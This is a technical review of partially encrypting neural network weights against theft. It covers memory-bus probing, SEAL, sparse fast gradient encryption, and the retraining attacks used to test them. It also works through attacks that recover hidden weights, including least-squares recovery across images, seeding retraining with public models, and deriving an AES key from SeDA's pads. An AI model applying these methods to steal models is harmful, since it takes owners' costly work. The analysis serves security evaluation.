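# Encrypting Only Part of a Neural Network's Weights, and Attacks That Recover the Rest

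## Why encrypt only part of a model, and how the protection is tested

Partial encryption, which many papers call selective encryption, protects a neural network from theft by keeping some of its weights secret and leaving the rest readable. Weights are the numbers a network learns during training. Anyone who has all of them and knows how the layers connect can run the network, sell it or study it for faults. Copying the weights takes about as long as copying any other file, and it spares a thief the data, computing time and skilled people needed to train the network.

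Engineers encrypt only part of a model because encryption slows the hardware down. The encryption ratio is the share of the weights they encrypt, and the plaintext remainder is the share they leave readable. In tests, how much a thief can do with the remainder depends heavily on the skills and data the tester assumes the thief has, and on what the tester counts as success.

### Reading weights off the memory bus

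GPUs and other neural network accelerators compute on a chip with little memory of its own. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, count about 9.7 million weights in VGG-11, a modest image classifier. At two bytes each, those weights take up about 19 megabytes, more than the few megabytes of shared cache on a typical GPU of 2020. GPT-3, an early large language model with 175 billion weights, needs about 350 gigabytes at the same precision. The weights are therefore stored in separate memory chips (DRAM), and the accelerator fetches them over a set of wires called the memory bus when it runs the network.

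Someone who owns the device can tap the memory bus, the wires between the accelerator chip and its DRAM. Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, give the example of a self-driving car whose owner takes it apart to reach the computer and records the model with a probe on the bus. They treat the chip and the packaged DRAM as safe and the bus as exposed. Min, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *TT-SEAL*, trust only the processor chip and treat the DRAM as exposed too. The difference hardly matters for weights, since weights stored in DRAM also cross the bus.

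Tapping a memory bus has become cheap, at least on servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) read the traffic of DDR5 server memory with equipment costing under $1,000, which they assembled from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost near $170,000. Their device is an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot. An accelerator's memory usually has no slot because manufacturers solder it to the board or stack it in the same package as the processor, so the $1,000 figure does not directly apply to accelerators.

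Chip makers mostly rely on whoever secures the building to stop this attacker. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, its technology for protecting a cloud customer's virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on that technology, also makes the operator hosting the machine responsible for the defence, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in guarded data centres resist such attacks better. Partial encryption, by contrast, was first used to protect models on cars, cameras and other devices in the customer's hands.

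### What encryption costs

Memory encryption uses a circuit called the encryption engine, located in the memory controller on the processor chip. The engine encrypts data leaving the chip and decrypts data coming back. The key stays on the chip, so the probe records only ciphertext. In counter mode, the engine generates a string of random-looking bits from the key, the memory address and a counter that rises with every write, then mixes that string into the data. Designs without such a counter are weaker because the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues exploited that weakness to extract signing keys, though they did not target model weights. Researchers studying partial encryption set such flaws aside and assume that the encrypted weights are unreadable.

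Some hardware can encrypt everything, but doing so can slow memory access. NVIDIA (2025) lists a server GPU, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, that encrypts the traffic to its external video memory in confidential mode. Suppose an encryption engine can handle a quarter as much data per second as the memory bus, which is close to the gap on the GPU that Zuo and colleagues simulated. Encrypting all the traffic would then cut memory speed to a quarter of normal. If three quarters of the traffic bypasses the engine, the engine and the bus finish together and the slowdown disappears. Encrypting less than a quarter of the traffic saves no more time.

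Like memory encryption, the other ways of hiding weights are slow. Some designers put part of the network inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the device's owner cannot look into. Others use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small digit-recognition network took 5,647 seconds to process 5,000 images under full homomorphic encryption, and 190 seconds when only five of its filters (small blocks of weights that each detect one pattern) were encrypted. Selective encryption is also used in federated learning for a different problem, protecting the training data that model updates can reveal.

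### Two aims that proposals merge

A designer who keeps some weights secret may want two things. The first is that a stolen copy fails as it stands. A thief who loads the plaintext weights read from the bus, with no values for the encrypted ones, gets a network that does little better than guessing, called the locked copy. The second is that the plaintext weights are of no useful help to a thief who is willing to rebuild the network.

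Encrypting enough of a model to make the copy useless does not guarantee that the copy is no help to a user, because training easily repairs some kinds of damage. Ren and colleagues hid three quarters of the filters in the first two layers of a traffic-sign classifier. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 38.0%, too low for use on a road. When they retrained the model on 1,000 labelled images, accuracy rose to 90.4%. Their method hides the filters whose removal does the most damage, but its goal is to prevent a user from rebuilding a comparable model.

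*Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022) includes a test that measures only whether hiding weights makes an attacker's copy of the model unusable. The attacker fills the hidden weights with zeros, an average value or random draws, and does no training. With the largest 10% of the weights hidden, the best guess reached an accuracy of about 44%, compared with nearly 80% for the original model and 10% for a network of zeros. When more than 20% were hidden, the attacker's advantage became insignificant. The paper takes this as evidence that hiding a portion of the weights can keep an attacker from inferring them. The test is good evidence that an attacker cannot make the copy usable by guessing, but it does not show what a few hours of training would do.

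### The retraining attack

The attack that does test for help with the rebuild has much the same shape in every study, whatever the authors call it.

1. The attacker learns the architecture, meaning the types and sizes of the layers and the way they connect. Memory access patterns on the bus, device specifications or the exposed layers themselves can give it away, and most testers simply grant the attacker this knowledge.
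2. The attacker builds an empty network of that architecture and copies the plaintext remainder into its proper places.
3. The attacker fills the gaps, either with random numbers or with the corresponding weights of a public model, a freely downloadable network of the same or similar architecture.
4. The attacker collects training data. Public images will do if they come with labels, and where they don't, the attacker can feed them to the stolen device and write down its answers.
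5. The attacker trains the network until it works again. The result is the substitute model.

The outcome depends on choices within these steps. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) start from a public model and overwrite its weights with the exposed ones. They argue that earlier designers had shown their schemes to be safe only against naive attackers who did not start from a public model. This argument is persuasive because many owners train their private model from a public one, so the public weights are a fair guess at the secret ones. Zuo and colleagues instead replace the missing weights with random numbers.

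Zuo and colleagues also freeze the weights that the attacker knows and train only the unknown ones. Ren and colleagues compared this with tuning the whole network and found that tuning everything was always better. A frozen weight is correct only alongside the original weights around it, and retraining replaces those with different weights that do a similar job. Zuo and colleagues suspected that their frozen weights disturbed the retraining, because attacks built on some of the substitutes did worse than attacks built without any known weights.

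A result like that is reason to doubt the test. An attacker can always discard the unencrypted weights and train from scratch, so having them cannot leave a competent attacker worse off. If the measured score is lower than what an attacker gets with no weights, the tester used a poor attack. For example, Ren and colleagues report that with every filter in the first two layers of the traffic-sign classifier hidden, retraining reached 5.4%, while training from scratch on the same 1,000 images reached 91.5%.

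How much an attacker recovers also depends on data and compute. With half of those filters hidden in the image classifier VGG16, Ren and colleagues' attacker reached 73.4% accuracy with 100 images and 83.6% with 1,000. Retraining a network of ten million weights takes little compute. For a model the size of GPT-3, compute may be the attacker's largest cost, and tests on small networks cannot show how much protection that gives.

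### Baselines and scores

Testers place an attacker's result between two reference points. The white-box baseline is the result when every weight is readable, so the attacker simply owns the original. The black-box baseline is the result when no weight is readable and the attacker can only query the model. Full encryption still leaves the black-box attack open, which makes it the best that any partial scheme can hope to match. The usual security condition puts this into a formula. Let $S$ be the set of secret weights, $A_{\text{sub}}(S)$ the accuracy of the substitute model when $S$ is secret, and $A_{\text{BB}}$ the black-box accuracy. The scheme passes if

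$$A_{\text{sub}}(S) \le A_{\text{BB}} + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerance. Min and colleagues set it at 3% and look for the smallest $S$ that passes. Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same condition, with a tolerance they call $\Delta$, and look for the cheapest configuration that meets it.

Both sides of the inequality depend on the attacker. A weak retraining attack makes the scheme look safe by lowering the left side, and a strong black-box attacker does the same by raising the right side. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zuo and colleagues gave their black-box attacker 5,000 images plus the device's labels for 40,000 more, and the substitute reached about 75% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues limited theirs to queries amounting to less than 1% of the training data, and the substitute for a ResNet-18 network reached about 20%. Exposed weights that pass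 against the first baseline could therefore fail badly against the second.

A different number describes how much of the damage retraining undoes. The recovered share is

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{retrained} - \text{locked}}{\text{original} - \text{locked}}.$$

A hypothetical network has an original accuracy of 90%. It scores 10% without the secret weights and 70% after retraining, and the black-box baseline is 60%. The recovered share of the lost accuracy is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 75%. The plaintext weights add only 70 − 60 = 10 points, because an attacker without them would still reach 60%. This gain exceeds a tolerance of 3 points, so the scheme fails.

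The recovered share needs careful interpretation because it depends on the locked score. If the locked copy in the example had scored 50%, the same retrained accuracy would have given a recovered share of 50%, even though the attacker would end up with exactly the same model. An owner can use the recovered share to judge how long the disabling lasts, but has to compare the retrained model with the black-box baseline to judge the value of the leak.

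The two measures can differ widely, as they do in Ren and colleagues' results. Their attacker retrains on 1,000 labelled images. Training from scratch on the same images stands in here for the black-box baseline, although it uses true labels rather than queries. The last two columns are calculated from their accuracies.

| Task and share of filters hidden in the first two layers | Original | Locked | Retrained | From scratch | Recovered share | Worth of the plaintext remainder |
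|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 50% | 94.3% | 69.0% | 92.7% | 91.5% | 94% | 1.2 points |
| Traffic signs, 75% | 94.3% | 38.0% | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93% | none |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 90.8% | 55.9% | 83.6% | 49.9% | 79% | 33.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, 75% | 90.5% | 24.9% | 58.2% | 49.9% | 51% | 8.3 points |

On traffic signs, the attacker recovers nearly all of the model's accuracy, yet the scheme passes the security condition. The images in each class look so alike that 1,000 of them are enough to train a good classifier from scratch, so the exposed weights add little. On CIFAR-10, the attacker recovers a smaller share of the accuracy, but the exposed weights help far more. With half of the filters hidden, they add about 34 points to the accuracy of an attacker with 1,000 images. Passing the condition means that partial encryption protects the model about as well as full encryption would,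 which may not be much.

Tests can measure how much data the unencrypted weights save an attacker, as well as the accuracy reached with a fixed amount of data. Qaiss and colleagues simulated, without measurement noise, a thief who infers weights from a chip's power consumption and recovers only the early layers. They kept those layers, reset the others and trained on CIFAR-10 until the copy's accuracy was within 1.1 points of the original's. The more layers they kept, the fewer labelled images they needed. Copies built on more stolen layers were also better for designing adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make the original network err. So an attacker with the unencrypted weights can need much less data to reach the same accuracy as one without them, and end up with a copy that is more useful for attacking the original.

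## SEAL: encrypting the half of the weights with the largest magnitude

SEAL is a partial encryption scheme that Zuo and colleagues proposed for image classifiers running on graphics cards and similar chips. It encrypts half of the weights in most layers, along with the intermediate results that go with them, and leaves the rest readable on the memory bus. They claim that the readable half doesn't help a thief, who could build an equally good copy just by querying the device. They support this with an algebraic argument, which proves less than they say, and a retraining attack, which was weaker than one a competent thief would run.

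### The gap between the engine and the bus

AES is the standard cipher for memory encryption, and Zuo and colleagues estimate that one hardware AES engine processes about 8 GB of data per second. An ordinary computer's memory bus carries 6 to 26 GB per second, so a few engines can keep up, and encryption slows the CPU by only about 5%. But a graphics card's memory bus carries more than 160 GB per second.

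The simulated card, NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 480, has six memory controllers. With one encryption engine in each, the engines together handle 48 GB per second, about 27% of the roughly 177 GB per second that the memory bus can carry. Encrypting all memory traffic cut the instructions the card completed per clock cycle by 45–54% during matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in running a network.

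A chip maker could add more engines. Zuo and colleagues call that "ruinously costly", because an engine usually takes up more than a square millimetre and less than a tenth of the chip's area is available for memory controllers. But their table of published engines includes one that handles 6.6 GB per second, takes up 1.1 square millimetres and draws 125 milliwatts. Twenty-seven of these would match the bus's bandwidth, taking up about 30 square millimetres and drawing 3.4 watts. On a 600-square-millimetre chip, the largest they mention, the engines would fill 5% of the area. That is a noticeable overhead, but a manufacturer might well accept it.

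### How SEAL picks the weights

SEAL works on convolution layers, which make up 13 of the 16 weight layers in VGG-16 and 33 of the 34 in ResNet-34. A convolution layer takes in a stack of images, called channels, and produces another stack. These stacks are called feature maps. The first layer of VGG-16 takes in three channels (the red, green and blue of a photograph) and produces 64.

For each pair of input and output channels, a convolutional layer has a kernel, a small grid of weights that is usually 3 by 3. To make an output channel, the layer slides each of that channel's kernels across the matching input channel and adds up the results. The kernels can be arranged in a table with one row per input channel and one column per output channel, so a kernel row holds every weight in the layer that multiplies a given input channel.

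The rule has four steps, which SEAL applies to each layer separately:

1. Add up the absolute values of all the weights in each kernel row.
2. Sort the rows by that sum.
3. Encrypt the rows with the largest sums, until the encrypted share reaches the chosen encryption ratio.
4. Encrypt the input channel that belongs to each encrypted row.

A programmer allocates memory for secret data with a special command, `emalloc()`, and for the rest with the ordinary `malloc()`. In the preprint's design, the controller reads a spare bit stored with each block of memory to determine whether to send that block through the encryption engine. Because SEAL ranks whole rows of weights, a large weight stays unencrypted if the other weights in its row are small.

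The choice to hide large rows is based on research on pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller. Rows with small sums tend to affect the output only weakly, and earlier studies found that engineers could delete them and restore the original accuracy by retraining. Zuo and colleagues infer that such rows "rarely affect the security" of the model.

That inference has a gap, because pruning shows only that the small rows are dispensable to someone who still has the large rows and the training data. A thief has the small rows but not the large ones, and wants to know whether the small rows make a better starting point for retraining than random numbers. Pruning experiments don't test that, so the case for SEAL depends on the retraining attack.

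### Why the feature maps need encrypting too

The bus carries feature maps as well as weights, because the chip writes each layer's feature maps to memory and reads them back for the next layer. These feature maps are large, and in VGG-16 the first layer's output is 21 times the size of the input image.

It is tempting to encrypt only the weights and leave the feature maps readable, but that gives the weights away. Written with matrices, a layer computes

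$$Y = X\omega,$$

where $X$ holds the input channels, $\omega$ the weights and $Y$ the output channels. An attacker who reads both $X$ and $Y$ off the bus can calculate $\omega = X^{-1}Y$. Strictly, the inverse exists only if $X$ is square and its rows are independent, but an attacker with more equations than unknowns can solve for the weights by least squares.

In the second layer of VGG-16, a single image gives the attacker far more equations than unknowns. Each output channel depends on 64 kernels of nine weights, or 576 unknowns. A 224 by 224 image produces 50,176 output pixels per channel, and each gives one linear equation in those unknowns. Networks usually replace negative sums with zero before passing them on, so the attacker can keep only the equations with positive outputs.

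SEAL prevents this by encrypting the input channels that match the encrypted rows. These channels pass through the encryption engine when the previous layer's output is written to memory, so they never cross the bus in readable form. Each multiplication therefore uses either an encrypted channel and encrypted weights or a readable channel and readable weights.

### The two-layer argument

Zuo and colleagues then ask whether an attacker could work out the hidden values by combining several layers. They offer a small example as proof that this is impossible. It has two layers in a row, $Y = X\omega$ and $Z = Y\omega'$, with two channels each and an encryption ratio of 50%. With bold type for encrypted values, the equations are

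$$\mathbf{X_0}\boldsymbol{\omega_{00}} + X_1\omega_{10} = Y_0 \qquad\quad \mathbf{X_0}\boldsymbol{\omega_{01}} + X_1\omega_{11} = \mathbf{Y_1}$$

$$Y_0\omega'_{00} + \mathbf{Y_1}\boldsymbol{\omega'_{10}} = \mathbf{Z_0} \qquad\quad Y_0\omega'_{01} + \mathbf{Y_1}\boldsymbol{\omega'_{11}} = Z_1$$

In the first equation, the attacker knows everything except the product $\mathbf{X_0}\boldsymbol{\omega_{00}}$ and can find it by subtraction. The last equation gives $\mathbf{Y_1}\boldsymbol{\omega'_{11}}$ in the same way. The authors conclude that the attacker learns these products but can't separate either one into its factors. They are right for a single input, since a product of 12, for example, could be 3 times 4 or 2 times 6.

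But the weights stay the same from one image to the next, while the channels change. Suppose the attacker records the products for many images and stacks them in a matrix $P$, one row per image. Then $P = HW$, where $H$ holds the hidden channels for each image and $W$ the hidden weights that lead to readable outputs. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$P = HW = (HA)(A^{-1}W).$$

The recordings determine the hidden channels and the hidden weights up to one unknown matrix $A$, as long as there are at least as many readable output channels as hidden input channels and the rows of $W$ are independent. This is far less secrecy than the one-image argument suggests, because the attacker faces one fixed unknown for the whole layer instead of a new one for every image.

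In the two-channel example, $A$ is a single number, a scale factor, and the readable weights are enough to pin it down. Let $p$ stand for the known product $\mathbf{X_0}\boldsymbol{\omega_{00}}$ and $q$ for the known product $\mathbf{Y_1}\boldsymbol{\omega'_{11}}$. Then $\mathbf{X_0} = p/\boldsymbol{\omega_{00}}$ and $\mathbf{Y_1} = q/\boldsymbol{\omega'_{11}}$. Putting both into the second equation gives

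$$p\,a + X_1\omega_{11} = q\,b, \qquad a = \frac{\boldsymbol{\omega_{01}}}{\boldsymbol{\omega_{00}}}, \quad b = \frac{1}{\boldsymbol{\omega'_{11}}}.$$

The attacker knows $p$, $q$, $X_1$ and $\omega_{11}$. The two unknowns, $a$ and $b$, are the same for every image, so two images are enough to find them.

Here is a case with numbers. Let $\boldsymbol{\omega_{00}} = 2$, $\boldsymbol{\omega_{01}} = 3$, $\omega_{10} = 1$, $\omega_{11} = 4$, $\omega'_{01} = 1$ and $\boldsymbol{\omega'_{11}} = 5$. An image with $\mathbf{X_0} = 1$ and $X_1 = 1$ gives the attacker $p = 2$ and $q = 35$. Another with $\mathbf{X_0} = 2$ and $X_1 = 1$ gives $p = 4$ and $q = 50$. The attacker solves

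$$2a + 4 = 35b, \qquad 4a + 4 = 50b$$

and gets $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0.2$. The encrypted weight $\boldsymbol{\omega'_{11}}$ is $1/0.2 = 5$, which is exactly right.

The same steps work with matrices in place of single numbers. When a layer has as many input channels as output channels, they work only if the encryption ratio is 50% or less, and SEAL uses 50%. Above that ratio, there are too few readable outputs to determine the hidden inputs.

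A real network is harder to attack than the example. Its 3 by 3 kernels mix neighbouring pixels, and replacing negative sums with zero leaves missing entries in the table of products, which an attacker would have to fill in while solving for everything else. The paper does not test such an attack, so whether one would succeed against VGG-16 is an open question. SEAL does encrypt four layers in full (the first two and last convolution layers, and the last fully connected layer) to stop an attacker from working inwards from the known inputs and outputs. The calculation above uses only channels that cross the bus in the middle of the network, so it doesn't start from either end.

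### The retraining test

To test SEAL, Zuo and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on 45,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and gave the attacker the other 5,000. The attacker generated 40,000 more by shifting those images slightly in directions that change a model's answer, and asked the device to label them.

The attacker could tell which layer each piece of data on the bus belonged to. They ran the retraining attack at each encryption ratio from 10% to 90%, starting the encrypted weights at random values and keeping the readable weights frozen.

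| Attacker's position | Accuracy of the substitute model |
|---|---|
| White-box baseline, nothing encrypted | about 94% |
| Encryption ratio 20% | about 80% |
| Encryption ratio 40% or more | almost the same as the black-box baseline |
| Black-box baseline, everything encrypted | about 75% |

At an encryption ratio of 20%, the readable weights raised the attacker's accuracy by about five points, more than the three-point tolerance that Min and colleagues later used. At ratios of 40% and above, they added almost nothing.

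These ratios understate how much SEAL encrypts, because they apply within each of the other layers and leave out the four that SEAL encrypts in full. VGG-16 in its standard layout has about 14.7 million convolution weights, of which about 2.4 million are in layers that are always encrypted. A stated ratio of 20% therefore encrypts about 33% of all the convolution weights, a ratio of 40% encrypts about 50%, and the ratio chosen for SEAL, 50%, encrypts about 58%.

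An attacker who knows SEAL's rule also knows that every hidden row has a larger sum than every readable row in the same layer. In experiments, using this fact during training didn't help the attacker, perhaps because forcing the rows to stay large interferes with training.

They also tested how well the substitutes could be used to fool the original network. From each substitute they made 1,000 adversarial examples, each of which made the substitute give a wrong answer chosen in advance, and counted how many also fooled the original. About 20% of the examples from the black-box substitutes did. For SEAL's substitutes, the share was close to that or lower when the encryption ratio was 50% or more, but it rose rapidly once the ratio fell below 40%. The accuracy results alone would have justified a ratio of 40%, but they chose 50% because of the adversarial examples.

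### What the attacker did not try

Judging by Ren and colleagues' comparison, freezing the unencrypted weights probably handicapped the attacker. The SEAL paper reports no run that let those weights change, so the 40% and 50% thresholds hold only for an attacker who keeps them frozen.

The random numbers used in place of the encrypted weights may also have handicapped the attack. The paper says they were drawn from a standard normal distribution, which has a standard deviation of 1. But it cites an initialisation method that uses much smaller numbers for wide layers, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 for a layer with 512 input channels and 3-by-3 kernels. If the numbers did come from a standard normal distribution, they were about fifty times too large for such a layer and would have drowned out the readable rows, which are the smallest in the layer. If they were scaled by the cited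 method, their size was reasonable.

More important, SEAL's evaluation did not test an attacker who replaces the encrypted weights with those of a public model. Adapting a public network to a private task usually changes most weights only a little, so the rows with the largest sums would mostly be the same in both models. The attacker could then download close approximations of the weights that SEAL hides. Random numbers are the least effective replacement an attacker would need to use. Zhang and colleagues later ran the missing test on a scheme that also hides the largest weights, and Min and colleagues retested SEAL's own rule for choosing which weights to encrypt.

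Zuo and colleagues also tested only one data budget, on a data set of ten classes. That budget was large, which makes the black-box baseline strong.

The test shows that an attacker who starts from random numbers, keeps the readable weights frozen and has plenty of queries gains almost nothing from knowing the smaller-magnitude half of each layer's weights. It gives little reason to expect that a better attacker would also gain almost nothing.

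### Simulated speed

SEAL's performance figures all come from a simulator of the GTX 480, a card that was ten years old when the preprint appeared. Across the three networks, encrypting everything cut the instructions completed per cycle by 30–38% and made each classification take 39–60% longer. With SEAL at a 50% ratio, instructions per cycle fell by only 5–7%, and classification time rose by only 5–7%. Between 55% and 61% of the original memory traffic still went through the encryption engines, partly because of the four fully encrypted layers.

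The simulated card ran a single convolution layer at 65% of its normal speed with everything encrypted and at 95% with half encrypted. For pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps and do little arithmetic, the speed rose from 54% to 87%. Leaving just 20–30% of the data unencrypted produced much of the gain, because it reduced the load on the encryption engines.

The preprint combines partial encryption with a new way of storing the counters, and both contribute to the improvement. In counter mode, each 128-byte block of memory needs an 8-byte counter, and fetching the counters separately added 31–35% more memory accesses under full encryption. SEAL stores each counter next to its data, in an extra memory chip like those in error-correcting memory. This avoids the separate fetches, but a manufacturer would have to add the chip. With partial encryption alone, the slowdown was still 5–18%,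 depending on the encryption mode.

*SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators* (2021), the conference version by Zuo, Hua and colleagues, repeats the security test but drops the counter storage and the claim of a 5–7% overhead. Compared with full encryption, it reports 1.4 times as many instructions per cycle and 28% less delay in the simpler mode without counters, and 1.34 times as many instructions and 26% less delay in counter mode. The preprint reports smaller gains for the same two combinations, about 31% and 20%.

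The preprint's abstract also misstates SEAL's benefit as a 39–60% cut in delay. In the body of the paper, 39–60% is the delay that full encryption adds. SEAL adds 5–7%, so it cuts total delay by roughly 25–33% compared with full encryption, which is close to the conference figures.

### What full encryption costs in later designs

SEAL is worth its risk only if encrypting everything adds a lot of overhead. Later designers of network accelerators report that it doesn't, at least on chips with slower memory.

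*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) presents a working prototype on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire for a particular task. The prototype encrypts all the weights, feature maps, inputs and outputs that leave the chip. Running AlexNet, GoogleNet, ResNet and VGG in eight configurations, it was between 0.2% and 3.1% slower than the same accelerator without encryption. Most of the slowdown came from the limited speed of its three AES engines, and a fourth engine would reduce the worst case to 1.9%. The paper also simulates a larger chip and reports an average overhead of about 1.05%, but it gives 5% for VGG, so the average may really be a factor of 1.05, which is a 5% overhead.

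Three other papers rely on simulation alone. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) reports a slowdown of less than 1% for encryption combined with tamper checks, compared with 15% for running networks and 24% for training them under general-purpose memory protection. MgX is faster because an accelerator reads and writes memory in a predictable order, so it can compute each counter on the chip instead of storing it outside. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a slowdown of less than 1% for its own design, but 2.9–11% for MgX, depending on the chip and on how large a block each tamper check covers. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same slowdowns for the rival designs and again almost none for its own. It shares several authors and the same simulated chips with *SeDA*, so it doesn't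 independently confirm the earlier results. It also reports that its design adds less than 1.6% to the energy used for memory access.

| Design | What it encrypts | Memory speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full encryption, simulated by Zuo and colleagues | everything | about 177 GB/s | 30–38% fewer instructions per cycle |
| SEAL, simulated by Zuo and colleagues | just over half of the traffic | about 177 GB/s | 5–7% fewer instructions per cycle |
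| GuardNN, built by Hua and colleagues | everything | low enough for three or four engines | 0.2–3.1% slower |
| MgX, simulated by Hua and colleagues | everything, with tamper checks | about 21 GB/s | under 1% slower |
| SeDA, simulated by Xuan and colleagues | everything, with tamper checks | 10 and 20 GB/s | under 1% slower |

Memory speed explains part of the gap between the first row and the last three. The later designs use memory roughly as fast as an ordinary computer's, and even Zuo and colleagues expected encryption to add little overhead at that speed.

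The papers also measure different bottlenecks. Zuo and colleagues found that the encryption engines were the bottleneck under full encryption and that the extra counter traffic mattered little. MgX and SeDA mainly remove extra memory traffic, and their simulations seem to assume the engines are fast enough. The MgX paper cites an engine that handles about 1 GB per second and adds 16% to the accelerator's logic. Keeping up with 21 GB per second would take about twenty of these engines.

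SeDA needs fewer AES engines, but its method weakens the encryption. It runs one AES engine per block of data and makes the extra pads (the random-looking strings that hide the data) by XORing the engine's output with the round keys, which AES derives from its secret key. Suppose two neighbouring 16-byte pieces of a block are both zero, which is common in feature maps. XORing their ciphertexts then cancels the shared output and leaves the XOR of two consecutive round keys. With a 128-bit key, an attacker can calculate the whole secret key from that, because the procedure for deriving round keys is public and reversible. Xuan and colleagues later switched to random combinations of round keys, which prevents this attack, but the pads within a block are still related. The small amount of hardware that either version needs is therefore not a fair estimate of what standard encryption would need.

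GuardNN's estimate for a custom chip is more useful because it uses ordinary AES engines. GuardNN calculates that 344 small engines would match the 34 GB per second of Google's first TPU, a data-centre accelerator, and would add 0.3% to the chip's area and 1.8% to its power. Scaling these figures in proportion to the GTX 480's bus gives about 7 watts and 6 square millimetres, a fifth of the area calculated earlier from the engines in SEAL's own table. At 1,000 GB per second, which recent high-end GPUs exceed, the engines would take about 31 square millimetres and 39 watts in the same manufacturing process, and less area in a newer one.

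That is still an estimate, and none of these papers measured full encryption at the speed of a graphics card's memory. NVIDIA sells a server GPU that encrypts its external memory traffic, so full encryption is at least practical. Someone designing a new accelerator can probably encrypt everything with a few percent more area or power, or a few percent less speed. SEAL reduces speed by about as much. SEAL is still faster than full encryption on devices that already have fast memory and only a few slow encryption engines, but their owners would have to leave half the model readable, relying on a test in which the attacker had no public model.

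## Encrypting a small number of weights to disable a stolen copy

SEAL keeps half of each layer secret. Other designers keep only a few hundred or a few thousand weights secret out of millions, and the stolen copy still does no better than guessing. They also claim that a thief can't repair the copy, but their evidence for that is much weaker.

### Sparse fast gradient encryption

In *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2019) wanted to protect chips that compute inside non-volatile memory. These chips store each weight as the electrical resistance of a memory cell and multiply in place, so the weights don't have to cross a bus. The cells keep their contents when the power is off, so a thief who takes the device can read the weights. Encrypting every weight at each shutdown would be slow and would wear out the cells,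 which typically survive between a million and ten billion writes.

The method corrupts a few weights in each layer. It only adds or subtracts a fixed number, $\varepsilon$, so it is encryption only in a loose sense. The secret is which weights changed and in which direction.

Finding the most damaging weights by trial and error would take too long. Cai and colleagues estimate that one accuracy test on 50,000 images takes 250 seconds, so testing VGG-16 in groups of 1,000 weights would take 399 days. They use the gradient instead, which gives, for every weight at once, the rate at which the network's error (the loss) changes as that weight increases. The method has five steps:

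1. Run a set of validation images through the network and add up the gradient for every weight.
2. In each layer, pick the $N$ weights with the largest gradients, ignoring sign, up to 0.1% of the layer.
3. Add $\varepsilon$ to the picked weights with a positive gradient and subtract it from those with a negative one.
4. Store the position and direction of each change as the key.
5. When the network runs, undo the changes in each layer just before using it, and put them back afterwards.

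Steps 2 and 3 follow from a simple approximation. If $g_i$ is the gradient of weight $i$ and $\delta_i$ a small change to it, the loss $J$ changes by

$$\Delta J \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

If the owner can change only $N$ weights, each by at most $\varepsilon$, the loss rises most when they choose the weights with the $N$ largest gradient magnitudes and set $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. In practice the changes aren't small. In one ResNet-18 layer, $\varepsilon$ was 0.2, while the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.034. The approximation is therefore only a guide to choosing weights, and the evidence that the method works comes from the measured accuracies.

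All four networks classify photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The last two columns give the original network's accuracy on adversarial examples that an attacker designed using the locked copy or the true weights.

| Network | Changes per layer | $\varepsilon$ | Original | Locked copy | Attacked using the locked copy | Attacked using the true weights |
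|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20 | 0.2 | 69.75% | 0.70% | 46.34% | 10.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 0.1 | 76.13% | 0.44% | 58.74% | 21.27% |
| ResNet-101 | 20 | 0.1 | 77.38% | 0.14% | 60.49% | 24.39% |
| VGG-16 | 30 | 0.2 | 71.59% | 0.82% | 37.59% | 11.66% |

Changing about 20 weights per layer disables ResNet-101. That is around 2,000 changes in a network of roughly 44 million weights. Each change takes at most 30 bits to record (7 for the layer, 22 for the position and 1 for the direction), so the whole key fits in 8 kilobytes. Restoring the first layer takes about 4 microseconds in the slower of the two memory types considered, and the chip can restore later layers while it computes earlier ones.

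Restoring the weights this way also wears out the memory, which the latency figure does not reflect. Each run writes to the same cells twice, so a cell that survives a million writes lasts 500,000 runs, or about six days at one run per second. Cai and colleagues suggest reserving the method for applications that run rarely, such as a phone's face recognition, or spreading the writes across the memory.

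The schedule also leaves only one layer correct at any moment. The paper presents this as protection against a thief who interrupts the device, since the other layers would still be incorrect. But a thief who can interrupt it repeatedly, at a different layer each time, could collect all the correct layers.

Their security tests mostly measure how well the changes are hidden. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the changed weights in ResNet-18 stay within the normal range of their layers, while at 0.5 many stand out. They also simulated a thief who recomputes the gradient on the locked copy, hoping to find the changed weights. The 1,000 weights with the largest gradients in each layer included on average 14.3% of the changed weights in ResNet-101 and 40.8% in VGG-16. Cai and colleagues argue that the search would be hopeless even if all 20 changed weights were among those 1,000, because there are about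 $3.4\times10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 weights from 1,000. That count assumes the thief has to guess all 20 at once, but someone with a few labelled images could try one change at a time and keep those that lower the loss.

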